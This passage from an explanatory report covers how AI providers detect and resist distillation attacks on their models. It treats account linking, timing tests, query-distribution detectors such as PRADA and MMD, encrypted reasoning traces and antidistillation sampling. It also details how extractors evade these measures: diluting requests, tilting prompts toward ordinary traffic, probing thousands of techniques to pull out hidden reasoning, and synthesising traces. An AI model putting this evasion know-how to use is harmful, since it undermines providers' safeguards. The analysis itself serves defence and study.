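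A provider can also run an experiment on the accounts it suspects. In Khilar's version, the provider secretly flips a coin for each request and, on heads, delays the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If the same script then sends its next request through another account, that request arrives later after heads than after tails. Because the provider flipped the coins itself, it can reshuffle the results afterwards and count how often chance would produce such a large effect. The test linked separate halves of the same campaign whenever the software moved straight on to a new account after each answer. At the 1% level, it wrongly linked none of the 50 groups of simulated ordinary users.

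Random pauses of up to two seconds were an easy countermeasure, making the experiment's effect disappear within the test period while slowing each script by about a quarter. Two seconds of random delay also lowered the ranking's score for one common design from above 90% to 69%, where guessing would score 50%. Khilar sees these methods mainly as a way to catch ordinary, unmodified software.

### From a group of accounts to a named company

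Attribution means identifying who is behind a group of linked accounts. A proxy network makes this harder because several developers can share its accounts. A graph that linked accounts only by cards and addresses would have put Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi in one group.

A proxy passes on the text of a request and some of the data attached to it. Coding requests often contain folder names, user names and internal project names. Anthropic may have used such details to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and match Moonshot's to the profiles of senior staff, although it says only that it used request metadata. Such matches can link accounts to a company even when the accounts themselves share nothing. Anthropic says Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as one operation because it used several kinds of account and several routes to Claude.

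The timing evidence against MiniMax is weaker by itself, because many honest customers also switch to a new model on the day of its release. It is stronger when combined with the metadata and infrastructure evidence that Anthropic says also implicated MiniMax.

A shared prompt pattern is weak evidence of who sent the prompts, because people copy techniques that work. OpenAI linked only a core cluster to Moonshot. Tom's Hardware reports that independent researchers were testing a related way of extracting hidden reasoning in early July, so some accounts with similar prompts may have been theirs. The 15,000 users who sent such prompts are better evidence of how far the technique had spread than of how many accounts one developer controlled.

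Anthropic says it tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. This removes more of the campaign at once when the attribution is right, but a mistake affects more customers.

### Where linking fails

Residential proxies and virtual cards remove the most useful links. The provider may still notice that many accounts use the same card issuer or proxy company, but thousands of legitimate customers may use them too. In the invented table, the weight of the match falls from 13.3 bits for a shared card to 6.6 bits for a shared issuer.

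Innocent people also share IP addresses. A university, an office or a mobile network can put thousands of users behind one address, and so can a VPN used by customers who want privacy. Someone in Singapore might share an address with a Chinese extractor's accounts just because both use the same VPN. A provider that banned everyone who shared an address with a known fraudulent account would ban many innocent users.

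Splitting a campaign across sellers hides most of the links between its accounts. If an operator spreads 1,000 accounts evenly over five sellers that don't share data, each seller can compare only its own 200. Together they can compare about 20% of the pairs that a single seller could. In the July case, Tom's Hardware notes, OpenAI had to work with other companies to stop accounts whose activity ran through their services.

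Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers, so it can't search their old requests for a template it has just discovered. Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements among the ways state-linked researchers evaded its controls. The timing tests don't need text, so they could still work if the provider keeps the times of requests. The provider could also compute and keep MinHash values instead of prompts, if the customer's agreement allows it.

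Operators who know about timing tests can give each copy of their script its own account. Each account then looks like a customer running a steady batch job, and Khilar proves that no timing test can tell the two apart. In simulation, an extractor that did this lost almost no speed when accounts had generous limits. When the limits were tight and it could run only eight copies at once, it kept only 55% to 61% of its speed. Low rate limits thus slow down an extractor that hides this way, though it can get around them by opening more accounts. Timing tests also cannot detect a proxy network that forwards real users' requests at random through random accounts, and such a network does not need to change its behaviour to avoid detection.

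Outsiders can't easily check how well any provider's linking works. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) reports that no public dataset labels real traffic as honest or malicious, partly because publishing one would show attackers what the provider detects. Lee built an artificial dataset and trained a detector for individual sessions, leaving the linking of whole campaigns for later work. On a combined measure of precision and detection rate, where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.993 against the true labels but 0.313 against the delayed and partly wrong labels that a provider's safety team would realistically have. A provider that tests a new linking method against accounts it has already banned could likewise underestimate the method, because every fraudulent account that only the new method finds would count as a false alarm.

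## Recognising extraction from the requests themselves

An extractor can give every account its own payment card, address and connection, but it still has to ask for answers worth training on. Providers therefore also look for signs of extraction in the text of the requests. They use classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories, and statistical tests that compare many requests at once.

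### What extraction requests have in common

In February, Anthropic described the typical signs as a very high volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content of the kind most valuable for training a model. A single request rarely shows any sign but the last. A consultant could easily have written the data-analyst prompt, which asks for insights based on real data with the complete reasoning shown, and it became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived.

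Requests that cover one skill systematically are better evidence of extraction than the choice of skill, which reveals little by itself because honest customers also want help with coding and data analysis. A programmer's requests tend to return to the same few projects, while an extractor needs thousands of unrelated tasks of the same type.

Some requests for reasoning are more distinctive than others. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the internal reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. Students often ask for worked solutions, but they have little reason to ask for the reasoning behind thousands of existing answers. Anthropic built systems to detect prompts that elicit reasoning for use as training data.

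Requests that use the model as a grader also have a recognisable form, usually a question, someone else's answer and a list of criteria. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had Claude judge the outputs of other models, score and filter training data, and write tasks with their solutions and tests. Xiaomi had Claude write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model. If the answers to be graded come from the model the extractor is training, the request may contain clues to which model that is.

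### PRADA and the distances between queries

Researchers began judging clients by their query patterns before chatbots were common. Mika Juuti and colleagues developed *PRADA* (2018) to protect image classifiers. At the time, an extractor often started with a few real images and made altered copies, each changed by a fixed amount, to learn where the classifier changed its answer.

PRADA measures how far each new image is from the client's earlier ones. It assumes that an honest client's distances roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Altered copies add a cluster of similar distances and distort the curve. The program checks for this with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

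W = (Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²,

where d₍₁₎, d₍₂₎, … are the distances in increasing order, d̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ reflect how normally distributed values would be spaced. W is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold.

Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected every earlier extraction attack with no false alarms. They also considered an extractor who knows about the test and sends dummy images to restore the bell curve, which took three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. In one test on a traffic-sign classifier, the extractor had to add 41,160 dummy queries to 6,680 useful ones. Changing the step size is another option, but it might produce a worse copy.

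Another kind of extraction evades PRADA without these drawbacks. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, explains that PRADA is suited to detecting attacks that mix real images with synthetic ones. The KnockoffNets attack sends ordinary images from an unrelated collection, for example by sending pictures of clothes to a classifier of handwritten digits. No image is an altered copy of another, so the distances between them look natural.

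Prompts for a language model are usually more like those ordinary images, because a person could have written each one. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* applied PRADA's original method to text. It caught 49.0% of extractors and flagged 51.6% of ordinary users, which is about as accurate as guessing at random. SEAT, a 2021 detector that looks for pairs of very similar queries, caught 15.0% of extractors and flagged 14.3% of ordinary users.

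### Comparing whole batches of requests

Shuze Liu, Qianwen Guo and Yushun Dong, who ran those tests, proposed comparing a whole batch of requests with ordinary traffic. A program first converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that requests with similar meanings get similar numbers. A function k then gives each pair of requests a similarity close to 1 if their embeddings are near each other and close to 0 if they are far apart. With x for ordinary requests and y for incoming ones, the detector calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

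MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

In an invented example, the average similarity is 0.30 among ordinary requests, 0.60 among an extractor's requests, and 0.25 between the two groups. Adding the first two averages and subtracting twice the third gives 0.30 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.40. If the incoming batch is also ordinary, all three averages are about 0.30 and the result is close to zero. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of ordinary requests with one another, so it needs no examples of extraction.

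The team tested this on 14 pairings of extraction queries with ordinary ones. The extraction queries came from four published methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension questions and text derived from Wikipedia. The ordinary queries included medical chats, film reviews and news articles. With batches of 1,500 requests, the detector flagged every batch made up entirely of extraction queries and only 0.3% of ordinary batches. It caught 93.7% of batches in which 10% of the requests were extraction queries, and 59.0% of batches in which 5% were.

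Dilution works so well because MMD² is multiplied by ρ² when extraction makes up a share ρ of a batch. At a share of 5%, the 0.40 in the example becomes 0.001. Random variation in the score falls roughly in proportion to the batch size, so when the share halves, the provider needs about four times as many requests to detect extraction equally well. In tests on five of the pairings, detection at a 5% share rose from 1.2% with batches of 100 requests to 74.4% with batches of 1,500. By the same rule, the provider would need batches of about 150,000 to detect a campaign that makes up 0.5% of traffic at that higher rate.

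Many accounts never send enough requests to fill a batch alone. At the average rates calculated earlier, an Alibaba account sending at the peak-day rate would reach 1,500 requests in less than two days, but an account forwarding requests for Moonshot would need about nine months. The provider therefore has to pool requests from several accounts, and unless it already knows which ones belong together, ordinary traffic dilutes the campaign's requests.

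The researchers tested an extractor that adapted by choosing queries that resembled ordinary traffic, on the single task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. When extraction made up 5% of the batch, detection fell from 84% to 70%, but it stayed at 100% when the share was 10% or more. The student's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.4%. Since guessing would score about 50%, evasion eliminated roughly a third of the student's gain over guessing. The researchers acknowledge that a more determined extractor could do better.

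The detector is less reliable if an extraction campaign is already running when the provider sets it up. When 5% of the supposedly ordinary reference requests came from an extractor, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7% of clean batches. It caught only 0.3% of batches with the same 5% share of extraction, because that mixture now counted as normal. A provider can avoid this by using reference traffic from customers it has good reason to trust, though those customers may not be typical.

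The 14 pairings probably also made detection easier than it would be for a large provider. In most of them, the ordinary customers all used the model for one task, whereas customers of a general chatbot ask about nearly everything. A batch of Wikipedia sentences, for example, stood out from film reviews.

### When the prompts come from real people

A later benchmark that Liu and Dong worked on, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), exposed this weakness. It tested three detectors on two simulated extractors that each sent 1,000 requests. One generated its questions from templates and follow-ups. The other drew its requests from a fixed pool, of which 80% were real people's chatbot prompts and the rest came from public question sets in subjects such as mathematics and science.

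| Detector | Batches caught, generated questions | Batches caught, mostly real chat prompts | False alarms on ordinary batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100% | 0% | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 100% | 5% | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 0% | 5% | 1 of 4 |

The false alarm figures are nearly useless because they rest on four batches. A detector that raised no false alarms in four batches could still have a true false alarm rate as high as 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Each batch also had only 50 requests. Larger batches might have revealed the second extractor, since a fifth of its pool was test-style questions that ordinary users rarely send. The benchmark included no extractor that changes its queries in response to the detectors.

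Using real prompts didn't consistently produce a worse student. In experiments with Meta's Llama models, the student trained on answers to the fixed pool of real prompts averaged 61.1% on six tests, compared with 59.1% for the one trained on generated questions. With Qwen models, the student trained on real prompts averaged 57.6%, and the one trained on generated questions averaged 63.3%.

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had an even better source of natural prompts, since they sent Claude their own customers' requests. The subjects, mistakes and changes of mind in those conversations were genuine. The coding tools that DeepSeek looked for attach standard instructions to each request, but a provider that searched for this text would also find it in legitimate users' requests.

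Replayed conversations can still contain clues, such as earlier replies that may be in the style of Xiaomi's own MiMo models when Xiaomi replayed the session. A customer who switches from MiMo to Claude halfway through a project would produce the same mixture, though probably not hundreds of times. Forwarded requests also come from many people, with different names, employers and languages, but so do requests from an honest company that builds its app on Claude.

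The requests an extractor uses to process the conversations afterwards can be easier to recognise. Anthropic reports that Xiaomi had Claude rebuild the developers' working environments from transcripts, turn long conversations into cleaner exchanges, and judge the quality of answers. Moonshot and DeepSeek used separate requests to recover Claude's reasoning. A provider that misses the forwarded conversations can still look for this processing. But the extractor could do some of it with its own model, and then only the natural requests would reach the provider.

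### How far an extractor can blend in

Statistics sets a limit on any detector that uses only the text of the requests. Its true positive rate T and false positive rate F must satisfy

T − F ≤ D,

where D is the total variation distance between the extractor's requests and ordinary ones, the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any set of possible batches. If the extractor's requests follow exactly the same distribution as ordinary traffic, D is zero. A detector that catches 30% of the extractor's batches then also flags 30% of ordinary ones, however cleverly someone designed it.

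But ordinary requests may not be the ones an extractor most wants answered. Khilar describes the campaign that is hardest to detect as an exponential tilt of ordinary traffic. If p(x) is the usual probability of a prompt x and v(x) is its value for training, the extractor sends x with probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(λ v(x)).

With λ = 0, the extractor copies ordinary traffic. A larger λ adds more of the valuable prompts but makes the campaign easier to detect.

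Khilar finds that the capacity of such a campaign follows a square-root law, which an approximate calculation can explain. If σ² is the variance of v among ordinary prompts, then for small λ, n requests give the extractor about nλσ² more training value than n ordinary ones would, while the statistical evidence against it grows as nλ²σ²/2. To keep that evidence constant as n increases, the extractor has to reduce λ in proportion to 1/√n. The extra value then grows only with √n, so four times as many requests give twice the extra value. The extractor also keeps whatever value the ordinary prompts have, which may be enough to train a useful student model.

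Khilar calls this kind of monitoring "a filter, not a wall". It forces extractors to choose less useful prompts or send them more slowly, and it catches those who do neither.

A result from cryptography concerns extraction requests that no practical program can tell apart from ordinary ones. Karchmer (2022) studied "observational" defences, which try to detect extraction from the distribution of a client's queries. He called a defence complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches extractors and stops them from reverse engineering the model. The published version, *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), proves that an efficient defence with a basic form of completeness cannot be sound for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. Such a tree is a branching series of simple checks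 whose size doesn't grow too fast with the length of the input.

The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. Someone chooses a secret string s of n bits and publishes random strings a, each with the bit

b = a·s + e (mod 2),

where e is usually 0 but sometimes 1. Without the errors e, anyone could find s by solving about n linear equations. With them, nobody knows a fast method. Karchmer needs the stronger, "subexponential" version of the assumption, which also rules out some algorithms that take far longer than polynomial time.

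His attack builds on covert learning, which he and Ran Canetti developed in 2021. Roughly, the extractor uses secret information to disguise its queries as ordinary random inputs, then uses the same information to interpret the answers. An observer without the secret would have to solve the hard problem to tell the queries apart from honest ones. The extractor doesn't need to know how the defence works or adjust its queries as it goes.

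This result doesn't show that extraction from language models is undetectable. The covert queries in the proof look like inputs whose parts vary independently, such as random strings of bits. The words in a prompt depend heavily on one another, so a random string of words would stand out. Language models also do much more than small decision trees can. Nobody seems to have built covert queries that read like normal prompts and train a useful student. The theorem also doesn't cover evidence from outside the queries, such as payment cards. If the assumption holds, however, the theorem rules out a general proof that monitoring queries is enough to detect extraction.

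### What providers disclose about their classifiers

Anthropic said in February that it had built several classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to find extraction in API traffic. In September, it said it had strengthened its classifiers when it launched Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic is confident that a set of requests belongs to an extraction campaign, it blocks the requests and bans the accounts. OpenAI also lists classifiers among its defences, alongside API protections and investigations of coordinated activity.

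Neither company appears to have published a true positive or false positive rate for these classifiers. OpenAI reports that one type of attack on its models' hidden reasoning used to succeed 54.0% of the time and now succeeds 0.2% of the time. These figures measure how often attackers obtained the reasoning, not how many honest customers a classifier flags. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. Outsiders can't tell whether this number reflects good detection without knowing how many of those accounts were innocent.

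Providers have reason to keep the details of their defences secret, because extractors test them. Anthropic describes a developer that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's defences stopped the vast majority, but the developer then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Publishing which phrases trigger a classifier would spare such a developer this testing. Publishing an overall false positive rate would reveal much less and would let customers judge the risk to their own accounts.

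### What the error rates mean among a million accounts

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are fraudulent, and its classifier has hypothetical rates of catching 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The classifier flags 4,750 fraudulent accounts and 9,950 legitimate ones, so about 32% of the 14,700 flagged accounts are fraudulent. If the provider banned them all, it would lose about two honest customers for every fraudulent account it removed. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 2,450 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

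A second test can help a lot. If the provider acts only on accounts that also fail a test of their payment details, with the same error rates, and the two tests make mistakes independently, about 4,510 fraudulent accounts and 100 legitimate ones remain flagged, so 98% of the flags are correct. The provider loses only 5% of the fraudulent accounts that the first test caught.

The tests may not be independent, though. If the second test measures volume, it will tend to flag the same research groups and software companies as the classifier, since they send many similar requests. If half of the wrongly flagged customers also fail the second test, 4,975 honest accounts remain flagged and fewer than half of the flags are correct. Evidence about identity or payment is therefore a better second test than another measure of the same behaviour.

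False alarms also add up over time. At the MMD detector's rate of 0.3% per batch, a customer who sends one batch of 1,500 requests every week has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the errors are independent.

*RAPID* (2026), which proposes a defence for image generators, similarly considers detectors of unusual queries useful for deciding which accounts to investigate but insufficient to prevent distillation, because an extractor who knows about them can change the behaviour they measure. A provider following this advice would use a flag to start a review and ban the account only after finding other evidence.

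### Honest work that looks like extraction

Researchers who evaluate a model send it thousands of questions in the same format, often on mathematics, coding or science. MMLU and GSM8K, two of the tests in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, have 14,042 and 1,319 questions. Running both once would mean sending over 15,000 requests, all repetitive and aimed at valuable skills. Repeating each question several times to reduce the effect of chance would multiply that number.

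Public datasets usually separate training questions from test questions, and a provider could check which set an account's questions come from. An evaluator needs the test questions, while an extractor has reason to avoid them, because a student model trained on them will get misleadingly high scores. Liu and colleagues drew their pool from training questions and removed any that also appeared in the tests. The check would clear some evaluators, but questions from private tests wouldn't appear in either set, and an extractor could add test questions as a disguise and discard the answers.

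Grading requests are even harder to classify. A company that runs its own chatbot might have Claude score 10,000 of the bot's replies to find out whether an update made the bot worse. An extractor might send the same replies with the same criteria but use the scores to train a model, a difference that arises only after the scores leave the provider's servers.

The same problem arises when customers generate synthetic data, meaning examples written by a model instead of collected from people. A shop might ask for 50,000 invented complaints to train a small program that sorts its email. Providers' terms generally forbid only the training of competing models, so the shop's requests could be allowed, but identical requests from a chatbot developer might break the rules. The provider could ask customers to describe such projects in advance and exempt the ones it approves. It would then have to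 check those customers carefully, because an approved account would be especially useful to an extractor.

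## Hiding reasoning and altering answers

Providers can also make their answers less useful for training, which helps even when they can't tell extractors from honest customers. They can hide the model's reasoning traces or change the text they return so that a student model learns less from it.

### Why extractors want reasoning traces

Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the "most valuable kind of data" for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Suppose a student model trains on the question "What is 17 × 24?" and only the answer, 408. It has to learn to produce the answer in a single step, and what it learns may not help with 18 × 23. If the teacher model's trace works out 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408, each step is easy to predict from the one before, and the same steps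 work for other numbers.

Traces also contain checks and corrected mistakes, and they are long. The DeepSeek-R1 traces examined in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) averaged about 6,100 tokens. Training adjusts the student model for every token, so it learns far more from a question with its trace than from the same question with a one-line answer.

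### Summaries and encrypted blocks

Providers usually show customers a short summary in place of the reasoning trace. Zhang and colleagues found that the median summary from GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, had 592 tokens, and that the reasoning behind it was typically about four times as long. OpenAI hides the reasoning but reports its length because customers pay for those tokens. For a problem about vectors, the summary gave a plan to compute two vectors, set them in proportion and solve the equations, but included none of the algebra.

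The model still needs its full reasoning when a conversation continues, for example when it gets back the result of a program it called. OpenAI therefore encrypts this reasoning and sends it to the customer's software as a block the customer can't read, as Tom's Hardware explains. The software returns the block with its next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store the reasoning. Anthropic uses "reasoning signatures" in a similar way.

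But the customer holds the block and can choose where to send it. In 2026, extractors and security researchers recovered protected reasoning by reusing it outside its original conversation. OpenAI says nobody broke its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations.

OpenAI closed a route that let someone who already had another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents. With GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, presented on 17 November, it also tied the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer rewrites an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it, according to OKDIARIO. Older models, whose protections are weaker, can no longer read the new models' reasoning. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that OpenAI also limits the reuse of reasoning across organisations.

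Standard cryptography can tie a trace to its conversation. Before sending the block, the server computes a hash of the conversation so far and seals it inside. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the conversation. When the block returns, the server hashes the conversation that came with it and ignores the block if the two hashes differ.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes Anthropic's version, called preserved thinking, in Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. API accounts opened on or after 31 August can't edit certain parts of the conversation that precede the reasoning. Anthropic also stops its older models from reading the newer models' traces, and a trace from Claude Sonnet 5.5 works only for the organisation that made the request. The editing rule seems to exempt older accounts, which would make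 a key stolen from an older account more useful to an extractor.

Even a sealed block doesn't stop the model from repeating its reasoning in the visible answer. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to get the reasoning while still giving customers ordinary explanations. Classifiers check incoming requests and outgoing text. The outgoing check must be fast because models usually stream their answers a few words at a time, and the provider can't take back words it has already sent. OpenAI's system can hold part of a stream that might expose reasoning.

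*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) explains that the classifiers also examine what the model sends to tools. When a model searches a database, for instance, it writes a query that the customer's software runs. If the model put its reasoning in that query, the customer could read it.

### How well the protections work

OpenAI tested its protections with automated attacks by six models, which could see only what a customer would see and adjusted their attempts based on the system's responses. The drop from 54.0% to 0.2% mentioned above compares GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra on attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

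Earlier reasoning used to be easier to extract than current reasoning but is now harder, probably because the API can refuse to reopen a block in the wrong conversation. Protecting current reasoning still depends on the model refusing to reveal it and on classifiers, which can make mistakes.

The s1 team collected 59,000 reasoning traces from Gemini. Collecting as many traces of current reasoning would take about 258,000 attempts at the old success rate and 6.6 million at the new one. If each attempt takes one request, Alibaba's accounts could have made 6.6 million attempts in little more than two days at their peak rate. But millions of failed attempts would give OpenAI plenty of evidence for finding the accounts.

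The average success rate can also be low even when one technique works nearly every time. If an extractor tries 1,000 techniques and two always succeed while the rest fail, the average is 0.2%, but the extractor can then drop the rest and use those two. The developer that tried 12,000 techniques on Claude did much the same. OpenAI's attackers also adapted, which makes it less likely that they missed an easy technique, but the published figures don't show how the successes were distributed across techniques.

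Anthropic measured actual extraction instead of test attacks, and says extractors now get 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the true reduction would be smaller if a technique escaped its detectors. KultureGeek adds that the extractors may have moved to other providers.

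Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough against the largest campaigns. It would cut Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to about 1.5 million, still nearly twice the size of DeepSeek's published fine-tuning set, though many of those exchanges would probably overlap. Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long its defences will withstand new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

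### What honest customers lose

Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1% for the two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. If that rate is per request, a company that sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked. It may also have to pay for them, because since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when the customer gets no answer. The same charges make repeated extraction attempts more expensive.

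The limits on editing affect developers who have ordinary reasons to change a conversation. Their software may shorten old messages to save tokens or remove a password that someone pasted in by mistake. Under OpenAI's rule, such an edit discards all later reasoning, and the model may have to work through the problem again at the customer's expense. Clubic reports that some developers had to adapt their software to Anthropic's restrictions.

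O'Shei, a software developer, objects to hiding the reasoning at all. He argues that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents that work on long tasks alone. He concedes that traces aren't always reliable but says they are often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, sometimes early enough to stop it before it deletes something. A summary might omit that sign. The provider could monitor the full trace for the customer, but it often doesn't know what the customer has allowed the agent to do.

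### What a student can learn without the traces

Hiding reasoning traces protects a model only if students learn much less without them. OpenAI tested this by training two copies of the same student model on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. It trained one copy on what customers normally see, which is the teacher's final answers, summaries and tool use. It trained the other on the same material plus the exact traces.

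After fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. Both students then went through reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO reports that the student with the exact traces kept its lead only with the largest amount of computation tested, and that the other student did better with less computation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the lead persisted at higher inference budgets, meaning more computation per answer.

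OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. This seems right for an extractor who stops after fine-tuning. But a developer that can afford reinforcement learning may be able to make up for much of what the student would have learned from the hidden traces. Perhaps the student learns from the traces to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough computation to finish.

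Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tried to get around the missing traces by synthesising new ones from a teacher's answers and summaries, then training students on them. In one experiment the teacher was DeepSeek-R1, whose real traces are public, so they could compare the synthetic traces with the real ones. They used 10,000 questions and had no help from any model as strong as R1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for students based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

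| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| Synthesised traces and R1's answers | 71.8 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 24.2 |
| R1's real traces and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Training on answers alone made Qwen worse, so hiding the traces protects a provider from an extractor who uses the visible text unaltered. But on JEEBench, synthesised traces gave Qwen about half of the improvement that real ones did, and gave Llama slightly more than the real ones. Synthesised traces helped little on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, where Qwen gained two points and Llama lost more than four, although real traces made Llama worse too.

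The researchers then used GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, collecting 10,000 answers for $173. Qwen's JEEBench score rose to 43.7%. This is weak evidence against hiding reasoning, because this time the researchers used R1 to help synthesise the traces, and R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests. Training on R1's own traces, which anyone can get for free, also gave 43.7%. When the researchers replaced R1 with a much weaker model, Qwen reached only 31.6%, about three points above its starting score.

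So the gain was modest in the case that should worry providers most, where the teacher is far ahead of any model the extractor can run. The gain could grow with more data, since the study used at most 25,000 questions. Summaries also helped the extractor: without them, Qwen's JEEBench score in the R1 experiment fell from 36.3% to 29.7%, barely above the untrained model's. A provider could remove the summaries too, but customers would then see no reasoning at all.

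### How antidistillation sampling works

Researchers have also looked for a way to show customers the traces while making them poor training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed changing how the teacher picks each token. Normally it draws the next token y at random with probability p(y). Their method draws it with probability proportional to

p(y) · exp(λ Δ(y)),

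where Δ(y) estimates how much a student's error would rise if it trained on y, and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ = 0, the teacher writes as usual.

The provider doesn't have the extractor's student, so it uses a model of its own as a proxy. Let θ be the proxy's parameters, q(y; θ) the probability it gives to token y, and L its error on a set of test problems. Training on y moves θ in the direction that makes y more likely, the gradient ∇log q(y; θ). For a small step, the error changes in proportion to

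∇L · ∇log q(y; θ).

A positive product means that learning y also pushes the error up.

Calculating this separately for every possible token would take far too long. The researchers' shortcut is to make a slightly damaged copy of the proxy by moving its parameters a small distance ε in the direction that raises L. Then

Δ(y) ≈ [log q(y; θ + ε∇L) − log q(y; θ)] / ε.

Training on a token tends to harm a student if the damaged copy gives that token a higher probability than the original does. The provider calculates ∇L only once, but it runs both copies alongside the teacher for every token the teacher generates, so each answer takes more computation.

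In this invented example, the teacher has three possible next tokens.

| Token | Δ | Usual probability | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most natural continuation | −2 | 60% | 35% | 2% |
| An acceptable alternative | 2 | 39% | 62% | 82% |
| A word from another language | 4 | 1% | 3% | 16% |

The weaker setting mostly swaps one reasonable token for another. The stronger setting harms the student more, but it makes the teacher write nonsense about one time in six.

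Savani and colleagues compared their method with ordinary random sampling at settings where the teacher was equally accurate. Students trained on the altered traces did significantly worse. However, *Answer-then-Edit* (2026), which proposes a successor, notes that stronger protection often makes the teacher notably less accurate and the traces less natural to read.

### Attacks on altered traces, and newer methods

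The damage can be visible even when the final answer is right. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives examples of antidistillation sampling in which the teacher switched to another language partway through its reasoning about an English question. Hartman and Choraria point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) that altered traces also differ statistically from normal ones, so an extractor can filter them out or ask again. Altered traces would also be of little use to a customer who wanted to read them to supervise an agent.

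An extractor who keeps the altered traces can still train on them selectively. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested a student that gives more weight to the traces it can learn most from. Antidistillation sampling was substantially less effective against this student than against one that weights all traces equally. The student needed no new requests to the teacher, so the provider would have had nothing further to detect.

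Student models can also recover through reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues this from tests of antidistillation sampling at three strengths. The tests used a student with 0.5 billion parameters and a teacher with 1.5 billion, which are tiny by commercial standards. But in OpenAI's study, too, the student without exact traces caught up in most conditions after reinforcement learning.

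An extractor can also discard the altered traces and generate new ones from the answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that no change to the reasoning can prevent this as long as the answers stay correct.

Newer methods try to avoid some of these problems. DOGe trains the teacher to write outputs that stay correct but differ as much as possible from what a proxy student would write. Other methods leave the teacher unchanged and rewrite the trace afterwards, so the answer can't get worse. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) does this to make traces less useful for training. *Answer-then-Edit* complicates the presentation to distract the student from the core reasoning.

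Hartman and Choraria limit how visible their changes are and concentrate them on the sentences that most influence the model's answer. Their method consistently hindered students with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The rewriting method in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) worked on students with up to 32 billion parameters. The companies that providers accuse of extraction train much larger models, and a larger student may be harder to mislead. *The Distillation Game* notes that the tests it reviewed of DOGe-style training and trace rewriting didn't include a student that adapts to the defence.

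### Altering answers for suspected extractors

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more selective approach, in which providers "subtly alter responses" for accounts they suspect of malicious distillation. The aim is to reduce what the extractor gains. A provider could introduce errors, leave out useful steps or have a weaker model write the answer.

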